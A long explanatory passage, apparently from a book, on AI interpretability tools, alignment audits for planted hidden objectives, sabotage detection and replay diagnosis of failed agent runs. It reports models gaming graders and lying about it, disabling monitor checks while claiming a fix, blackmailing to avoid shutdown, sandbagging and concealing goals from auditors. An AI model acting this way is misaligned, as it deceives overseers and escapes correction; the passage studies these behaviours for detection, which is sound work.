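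Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared thousands of words of description with the underlying texts to find out which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

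All of these rules come from claims about the text, which anyone can check. An investigator usually wants to know what the model was representing beyond the text, such as a suspicion about the user, and can't look that up. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might read an activation and infer something plausible that the original model never worked out. It is best to treat a description as a lead and check it with an intervention, an attribution graph or a search of the training data.

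The amount of text the verbaliser has to generate is another limit. It produces about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of description. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript much longer than that, and agents' transcripts often are, so someone has to choose which passages to examine.

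### The template lens

An approach that takes less work is to list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), another study of Claude models, introduces the Jacobian lens for this. It measures how a small change in an activation affects the words the model is likely to produce, now or later, and averages this over 1,000 prompts. The result is one fixed calculation per layer that turns any activation into a ranked list of tokens.

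The lens can return only single tokens, so it may return only part of a longer word. In a test where a model considered blackmailing someone, the lens returned only "black". The template lens, from the same study, can return the whole word.

To build one, the researchers listed about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the point where the word would come next. The template for a word w is

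t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average activation just before w, and μ is the average over the passages for all the words. Subtracting μ removes what every passage has in common. Σ measures how much the activations vary and which ones vary together, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to differences that occur often. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. To read a new activation, an investigator multiplies it by each template, number by number, adds up the products and ranks the words by their totals.

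The researchers also used the templates to intervene in the model's computation. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". After the researchers replaced the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven in the model's activations, it answered "German".

In early layers, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate steps, which could mislead someone trying to work out the order of a computation. A few words also appeared near the top of many lists for no apparent reason, and the researchers removed them. Even in the final layer, the word the model was about to write was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time.

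*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), a study by outside researchers, found the template lens weaker still on harder material. It tested the lens on five open models with 2,400 prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it. One prompt asked for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model had to get from "black hole" to "event horizon". The template lens ranked the hidden concept in its top ten for 21.7% of prompts. The researchers' own method, which has the model complete promising first tokens into whole phrases, reached 36.6% with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a newer variant. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but the low score is a reason not to treat a concept's absence from the list as evidence that the model wasn't using it.

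*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, reaches a similar view of the Jacobian lens. The reviewer expects the lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses and to produce many false positives, and doubts that it will reliably flag everything important.

### Probes for live traffic

A template is close to a linear probe, the simplest tool of this kind. A probe checks for one thing that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether the model is reading Python code. The researcher collects activations from examples with and without Python and finds a set of weights w that separates them. One way is to subtract one group's average from the other's. For a new activation h, the probe computes

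score = w · h + b

where w · h is a weighted sum like the one a unit computes, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as a detection.

A probe takes little enough computation to run on every request that a company's model handles. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications per token. If its activations at one layer are 8,000 numbers, a probe adds 8,000 multiplications, or about a ten-millionth of the model's computation. Ranking all 12,700 templates at that layer would add about 0.15%, so a template lens could also run live. An autoencoder could not run live because it would have to write 500 tokens for every token it described.

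A probe can therefore stop an action before the model completes it, but it has to be accurate. If a company handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous, a probe that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 would raise about 1,090 alarms. Only one in 12 would be real, so the company would need a second check before it blocked anyone.

A probe may also score well by detecting information that is present in the activations but has no effect on the output. To find out whether the model uses the information, an investigator has to change it and check whether the output changes, as with the features for 6 + 9.

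Different tools can also give different results for the same activation. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the Jacobian lens. After the researchers removed the part of the activations that the lens reads, the output of a probe for Python code hardly changed. Past-tense sentences gave the opposite result, strongly activating a probe for tense while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. An investigator using only one of the tools would have missed something in each case.

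### Reading the computation after the run

A runtime explanation describes what a model computed while it ran, but investigators usually produce it afterwards, from the recorded text and the same weights.

An investigator can recompute a language model's activations from a transcript because the software's choice of each next token is the only random step in the run. The transcript already contains the chosen tokens, so she doesn't have to repeat those choices. She gives the model the whole transcript, and it computes the activations at each token from the same text as before.

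The match is not quite exact, because computers round numbers and the order of the additions can affect the result. With three digits of precision, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Different chips, or the same chip handling a different number of requests at once, may add the same numbers in a different order.

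These differences matter much less when the model rereads a recorded run than when it repeats the run, because the recorded tokens are fixed. When the model writes a new continuation, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and everything after that may diverge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that whether Claude Opus 4.6 gave odd or even numbers in their reward experiment depended partly on such numerical details.

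This is also why hardly anyone needs to save activations. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer for each token produces 6.4 billion numbers over a 10,000-token transcript, or about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each. The text itself takes up about 40 kilobytes. Uber's log was valuable because it held the software's intermediate results, but anyone who still has a language model's weights can recompute its intermediate results from the transcript.

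Investigators have mostly worked this way. In one of Claude Mythos Preview's training tasks, the instructions prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer ones). The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. Its written output gave no reason for the line, but when researchers ran an autoencoder on the transcript, the resulting descriptions referred to misleading the task's grader. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises this as the model thinking about how to avoid detection. Anthropic also used autoencoders on recorded activity to investigate Claude Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package.

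The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also covers large-scale monitoring of activations, again on transcripts from training.

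## Searching for a planted objective with and without access to internals

The researchers who traced 36 + 59 knew which output they wanted to explain. In an alignment audit, investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour without knowing whether the model has any. An ordinary model is a poor test of their methods, because nobody knows what they should find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore planted an objective in a model and asked four teams who knew nothing about it to investigate.

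### Planting the objective

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Reward models have flaws. If one scores recipes higher when they contain chocolate, the language model may learn to put chocolate in every recipe. Marks and colleagues gave their model the hidden objective of exploiting such flaws. It gave answers that reward models supposedly prefer, even when users would not want them.

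According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model first learned about 52 supposed biases of reward models from synthetic (invented) documents. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Concealment was part of the objective, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

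The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers left five biases out of the later training, so the model had learned about them only from the documents. It exploited those biases too, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of specific behaviors.

### Three teams out of four

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features much like those in the attribution graph for 36 + 59. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

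The training against confession probably explains much of that failure. In the replication, an automated questioner often got the model to talk about reward-model biases before this training but almost never afterwards, even when the questioner already knew the secret. Someone chatting with such a model would notice odd habits, such as needless decimal places and unrequested film recommendations, but the model gives harmless reasons when asked about them.

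One game with four teams is weak evidence that auditors need access to internals. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would be the one without access a quarter of the time. Teams also vary in skill, and they can't play again once they know the answer.

The game also mixed access to the model's internals with access to its training data. The data included documents that described the biases in plain words, so a team could learn about them by searching the data, without examining any activations. The work on activations also drew on the data, because Marks and colleagues had trained their sparse autoencoder on the synthetic documents, so the game can't show how a team with only the weights would have done.

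Sheshadri and colleagues came closer to that situation by using a ready-made autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They found a feature that was active both on the synthetic documents and when the model exploited several biases, for instance by quoting a country's population in brackets or encouraging users to vote. But in the original Llama model this feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers don't know whether finding it would have led a team to the objective.

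Some purely behavioural methods worked on the original model. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about its biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% did. At that rate, 20 samples have a 91% chance of including at least one that does. Both methods require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows. In the replication, both stopped working after the training against confession.

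### Agents that can play the game again

Language-model agents can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

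Anthropic found that the agent's wins depended on both the interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning. This is better evidence for the value of internals than the contest between human teams, though the agent still benefited from the training data. Anthropic also developed the agent on this game, so the success rates may be too high.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. This 70% success rate can't be compared directly with the 42% for interpretability, because the two tests used different models. A human also had to review the many suspicious transcripts the agent produced. One of the three behaviours it missed was deliberate underperformance on research, which Anthropic says could be mistaken for ordinary weakness.

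### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and invented citations on AI safety. For each behaviour, they trained some models on synthetic documents describing it and others on transcripts of conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each model not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods. The milder method had the model imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. These combinations gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

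The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

Three of the behavioural tools are text completion, in which the model continues plain text outside the chat format; user sampling, in which it writes the user's next message; and prefilling, in which the agent supplies the first words of the model's answer and the model carries on. The researchers tested each tool both with prompts the agent devised and with a varied set from a helper model.

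| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

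Behavioural tools clearly outperformed tools that use internals. The researchers tested five tools that use internals, and the average success rate with these, calculated from the differences they report, was about 35%, no better than with chat alone. Honesty steering lowered this average. It often made models admit to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent then wasted time on false leads. The average for the other four was between 38% and 39%.

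Access to internals did help with some models. The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. They made almost no difference on the matching models trained on transcripts. With the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and by 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones.

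One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation in discussions of specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs on a document-trained model. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by showing features related to AI governance, which gave the agent a topic to ask about. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But prefilling and text completion with a helper model each reached 15 without access to activations.

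Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped find it. User sampling with a helper model revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained model and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one. When asked to write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

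This example suggests that the best behavioural tools work by getting the model to reproduce parts of its training data. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that learned their behaviour from plain-text documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Much of the success in both *AuditBench* and the original game may therefore come from information about the training data, which investigators get either by searching the data or by recovering some of it through prompts.

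The hardest targets were the transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment training. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The low scores for internal tools partly reflect the agent's limitations. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The hidden behaviour was writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed it. It also neglected useful behavioural tools, never using text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. Models far more capable than Haiku 4.5 existed by late 2026, and the ranking could change if one of them were the investigator.

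The targets were also artificial. All the main results come from one base model with behaviours added by narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. An objective that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find with either kind of tool.

### Catching an overt saboteur

Anthropic also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one version switched off the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. The researchers added two harmless versions for comparison.

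Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who helps run Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all of them correctly, assigning a probability above 97% to each saboteur and below 50% to each harmless model. The incriminating evidence came from what the models wrote and did, including their reasoning text, not from their activations.

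On its own, the automated part of the audit would have caught only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage when assessing individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The harmless models also behaved erratically, which hid the difference between them and the saboteurs. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

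This is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, at least when a person reads the worst transcripts, but weak evidence about models that hide their aims. All three saboteurs sometimes did things that no one could mistake for an accident, even though two of them had learned from examples of subtle sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say a model whose sabotage always looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to detect. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their automated agents do effectively.

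### What a clean audit shows

In all these tests, someone knew the right answer, but nobody did in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. The audit found that the model sometimes took excessive measures to complete a difficult task, and that earlier versions had in rare cases apparently tried to cover this up. It found no sign of a hidden goal.

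Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers three explanations for an audit that finds no unknown dangerous tendencies. The model may have none, it may have hidden them during the audit, or the audit may never have triggered them. Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model has none.

Anthropic's case that Mythos Preview is not hiding bad aims rests on the model's limited ability to keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote long reasoning, it succeeded only about 3.8% of the time, though earlier models almost never succeeded. In another test, it could not reliably keep a password from an investigator agent over a long conversation. A coherently misaligned model, one whose bad aims influence most of what it does, would have to avoid giving itself away throughout the assessment, and Anthropic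 thinks Mythos Preview could not do that.

Anthropic acknowledges a gap in this argument. The tests put the secret in the prompt, and such a secret may be harder for a model to conceal than a goal it acquired in training. Anthropic also considers it unlikely that the model deliberately did badly on the tests, but can't rule it out.

The third explanation is harder to dismiss. An audit can't cover every situation, and clean results don't show how often the model would fail in situations that weren't tested. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on records of its own staff using the model, because the harm it is assessing would occur during that use. It also draws on experience with earlier models and on monitoring during training. It accepts that all of these sources could miss narrow misbehaviour, such as a response to one unusual kind of input.

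In a recent exercise, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to introduce flaws into code only in certain circumstances. The audit did not happen to create those circumstances, so it missed the behaviour, though the company's monitoring of models in use did detect it. Anthropic considers the miss consistent with its claims, because it had never said that audits catch rare behaviour. That is fair, but the audit is therefore evidence mainly against misalignment that shows up often. Anthropic counts its three earlier exercises as successes, including one in which an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

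Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, objects to Anthropic's reasoning, focusing on the claim that the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood calls this the reliability of the assessment, and the whole inference depends on it. Suppose we estimate before the audit that a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden goal, and models without one always pass. If the audit misses one hidden goal in ten, a clean result lowers the 5% to about 0.5%. If it misses nine in ten, a clean result lowers it only to about 4.5%.

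Nobody knows how often an audit would miss a hidden objective in a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic's audits caught all three overt saboteurs but missed the model that introduced flaws only in particular circumstances. Single automated agents failed in 78% of runs on the hardest group in *AuditBench* and in 87% of runs at the hidden-objective game. Those agents were probably much weaker than a full audit by Anthropic's staff, so their failure rates may overstate how often such an audit would miss an objective. But the overt saboteurs made no effort to hide, so the zero miss rate on them is too optimistic for a model that tries to hide.

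A training error further weakens the evidence about secrecy. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, the software that calculated rewards could read the model's chain of thought. A model trained this way may learn to leave unwelcome content out of its reasoning, where auditors would look for it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was at least the second independent incident of its kind. Anthropic, which disclosed the error itself, wrote in its update that the effect on the final model is uncertain but that the error may have influenced the model's ability to keep secrets.

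The two organisations seem to disagree less about the immediate danger. Redwood Research does not regard current assessments as critical, because it thinks models at this level are unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes a similar position in *Claude Mythos*. He accepts Anthropic's view of this model for now, but sees the missed model as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations. Developers could less easily assume that a more capable model is harmless, or rely on its inability to keep a secret.

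Access to internals has so far added only a little to the evidence that Mythos Preview has no hidden goal. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising a test and repeated some of the audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This is some evidence against a goal that the model conceals only during tests, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose such a goal.

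UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reached a similarly limited conclusion. Mythos Preview did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in the institute's evaluations. But every model the institute tested could reliably tell those evaluations from real use when asked, so it does not conclude that models will never undermine safety work in practice.

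## Diagnosing failed agent runs by replaying them

Unlike an alignment audit, which looks for undiscovered faults, diagnosing a failed agent run starts with a known failure, and the investigator has to work out which step led to it. One way to test a suspected step is a replay, in which she restarts the agent just before that step and changes it. If the agent now succeeds, that is some evidence for her diagnosis.

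*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replays to grade a language model's diagnoses of failed runs. The model reads the full record of a run, is told that it failed but not why, and names one step and an action to replace it. Software resets the agent's environment to the moment before that step and carries out the replacement. The same agent then continues on its own five times, and the model's score depends on how often the agent completes the task.

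### An online shop's back office

The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online retailer, where they could look up orders, read company policies, issue refunds and send emails. In one kind of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries, and the agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds and ignore a false claim in the customer's message. In another kind of task, the agent has to apply a product recall to every order from the affected batches. At the hardest level, some of the information appears only in images, such as a handwritten date on a delivery slip. A program checks the final state of the shop, including every refund to the cent, so nobody has to judge the agent's performance.

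The agents ran on small models, which fail more often than large ones. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed the task at least twice in three attempts and rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action. This left 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps.

An agent may also succeed on a second try by luck. When the researchers restarted agents at a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They therefore compare every diagnosis with a placebo, in which the agent's own action goes back in at the chosen step and the agent again continues five times:

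causal repair = (successes with the replacement)/5 − (successes with the original action)/5

A diagnostician could also cheat by hiding instructions to the agent in an email or a refund note. To prevent this, the software deletes or shortens any free text in the replacement, so the diagnostician can help only through the action itself.

### One customer and 13 diagnoses

In one run of 44 steps, an agent issued a series of refunds to a customer, emailed him at step 43 and then declared the task complete. The checker found nothing wrong with the refunds, but the email lacked something it required. The 13 models that served as diagnosticians disagreed more about this run than about any other:

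| Diagnosticians | Step | Replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Two models | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
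| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The seven best diagnoses score +80 points. Gemini's diagnosis scores −60 because it replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. In its placebo runs, the agent repeated its original refund at step 42 and then wrote a new email. Three of these five runs succeeded, so the faulty email in the recorded run was partly bad luck.

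### Scores and baselines

Across all 62 runs, the best models repaired about half of the failures:

| Diagnostician | Success after replacement | Causal repair (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 51.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.3% | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53.5% | 47.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | 45.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 49.0% | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 42.9 |
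| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | 42.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.8% | 38.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.7% | 37.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 36.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 32.3 |
| Random step, original action | 27.7% | −0.6 |

The order of the models means little, because each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way and none of the 78 differences between pairs of models is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 15 points higher, which would have put it fourth.

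Earlier benchmarks compared the named step with a label from a person or another model. On some of them, a program that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. That strategy works badly in this test, where GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 when Canale and Soulis made it choose the last step of every run. Agreement with other diagnosticians is also a poor guide to success at repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

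A single diagnosis is also less reliable than these averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all the runs a second time, it named the same step in only 74% of them, and its score on a given run changed by 21 points on average. An investigator with one failed run should probably ask for several diagnoses and replay each one.

### Supervising an agent live

Diagnosticians have the advantage of knowing that the run failed. Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors, which saw the run only up to the current step. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, but it could intervene only once per run. The researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures and deducted five points for each intervention.

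| Supervisor | Net score, all 87 runs | Causal repair live, failing runs | Causal repair afterwards, same runs | False alarms in 25 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | – | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was much worse at preventing failures than at diagnosing them, while the other three models scored on both showed no clear difference. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent look something up, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could then read the right document and still make its mistake later. This result comes from one model in one simulated shop, but it is a reason to test supervisors on live runs before relying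 on them.

### Does a repair identify the cause?

Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A diagnostician can repair the run by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40. Canale and Soulis accept either answer, because an operator mainly wants a correction that works. But most people would say the failure began at step 5, and we can't learn that from the score.

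Some researchers define the faulty step as the one whose correction makes a failed run succeed, a rule that *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states formally. The rule identifies two steps in the refund example, and it identifies none when an agent makes two independent mistakes, because correcting either mistake leaves the other in place. The replays fit this pattern. Runs that ended with three or more kinds of error had an average repair of 13 points, compared with 74 for runs whose only faults were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email. For five of the 62 runs, no model found an action that led to even one success. Wang and colleagues give other reasons the rule is limited: the fault may be in the prompt, before the first step, and a run can appear to succeed with a false answer.

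A diagnostician can also repair a run without understanding what went wrong. More than half of the failures came from the level with images, and in 17 of those 33 runs the agent never opened an image. Two of the diagnosticians can't process images, so they could not have known what the images showed. They still came sixth and seventh out of 13 at this level, probably because making the agent open an image was often enough to repair the run.

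A high causal repair is good evidence that the run could still succeed from that step and that the replacement caused the success. Like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with newer software, it shows a way to avoid the failure but not why it happened. To find out why an agent skipped the policy, an investigator has to look at what came before the action, and the obvious place to start is the agent's reasoning text.

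### Resampling a line of reasoning

An investigator can replay reasoning in much the same way, by resampling. She cuts the chain of thought at some sentence, has the model write the rest many times, and compares the outcomes. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues resampled every sentence in 20 solutions that a model with 14 billion weights wrote to hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could replace it.

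In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and its first zero doesn't count. The model was at first working toward an answer of 20, which includes that zero, and the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, doesn't detect this rise because the calculation takes many more sentences to finish.

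To measure a sentence's effect, Bogdan and colleagues first discard the continuations in which the model replaced it with a sentence of similar meaning. They then compare how the final answers are distributed:

importance = Σ p(answer without) × ln [ p(answer without) / p(answer with) ]

The sum runs over all the answers, and zero means the sentence had no effect. Suppose that 60 of the 100 continuations with sentence 13 end in 19 and 40 end in 20. Of the other 100, 50 replace it with something substantially different, and 15 of those 50 end in 19. The shares without the sentence are then 30% and 70%, and its importance is

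0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) = −0.21 + 0.39 = 0.18

If only five of the 100 continuations had replaced the sentence, the 30% estimate would have been little more than a guess. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the measure is unreliable with fewer than about ten such continuations.

The same method can show how one sentence leads to another. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a sentence with a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" 39 percentage points more likely. Overall, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences with calculations did.

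### Sentences that looked decisive

Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model writes the same thing two sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the reasoning. They applied this to a well-known test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models then threaten to expose him.

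Macar and colleagues resampled 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models, with 100 continuations per sentence. Removing statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", hardly changed the outcome, although such statements are common in these runs and a reader would probably take them as the motive. They were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their importance was around 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. For an outcome that happens half the time, this corresponds to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points.

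The researchers found a similar pattern when a model screened job applications. A rejection followed the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" 99% of the time, so the sentence predicted the outcome almost perfectly. But it had only a tiny effect on that outcome because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

This result shows that such a sentence in a transcript is weak evidence about why the model acted. It doesn't prove that the models had no drive to preserve themselves. Macar and colleagues say the result is not definitive, because their method tests only the effects of written sentences, and a model may represent a goal internally without writing it down.

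Sometimes no single sentence in the reasoning determines the answer. In another experiment, the researchers told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and they selected 40 chains of thought that adopted the answer without mentioning the hint. They copied progressively longer opening sections of each into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices along the way.

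The effect of an edit to the reasoning also depends on whether the model wrote the inserted text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns, blackmail rates barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit its own reasoning. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter.

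### What the record has to contain

An investigator can replay a failed run only if someone saved enough of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of information for investigating failures: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. The paper links this list to three possible kinds of cause: how developers built the system, the circumstances of the task, and errors in the agent's own understanding or decisions.

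An investigator can't distinguish these causes using only a transcript of the model's words. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, a programming agent fails to fix a bug because it never received all the error messages. The fault lies in the scaffolding, the ordinary code that assembles the model's prompts and passes its commands to tools. To discover this, an investigator needs both the tool's full output and the exact text the model received. Public incident databases seldom include either, because they rely on voluntary reports and leave out sensitive material such as chains of thought.

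*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder that saves such material as an agent runs. It stores requests to the model, the model's responses, tool calls and the versions of the installed software. The operator can seal the record with a digital signature that covers a fingerprint of every file, so that later changes are detectable. In the recorder's main replay mode, the agent's program runs again but receives the recorded responses instead of calling the model. If the program makes a request that has no recorded response, the replay stops with an error. This can expose a fault in the scaffolding, but the model never runs, so the replay can't show what the model would have done differently.

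The recording settings chosen before an incident can determine how much of the run can be replayed afterwards. For some tools, NovaFabric keeps only a fingerprint of each result unless the operator has chosen one of its fullest recording levels. A fingerprint can confirm that a result is unchanged, but a replay needs the result itself to feed back to the agent.

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose the reverse kind of replay, in which a model runs again and receives the recorded tool results. This works only while the model makes the same requests as before, because the record contains no result for, say, a file that the original agent never opened. Their system also asks the agent to write down its reasons at each step. They warn that these may be rationalisations, so separate software logs the actual tool calls. The log can show, for instance,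 that an agent reported a search in Montreal but sent a request for Ashburn.

Canale and Soulis avoided the problem of missing answers because their whole shop is a simulation. Their software rebuilds the state before any step by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that every result matches the record exactly, and the agent can then request anything. An investigator of a real incident can't unsend emails or restore other people's websites, so she has to build substitutes, and the agent may behave differently if they are unconvincing.

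### Different text at temperature zero

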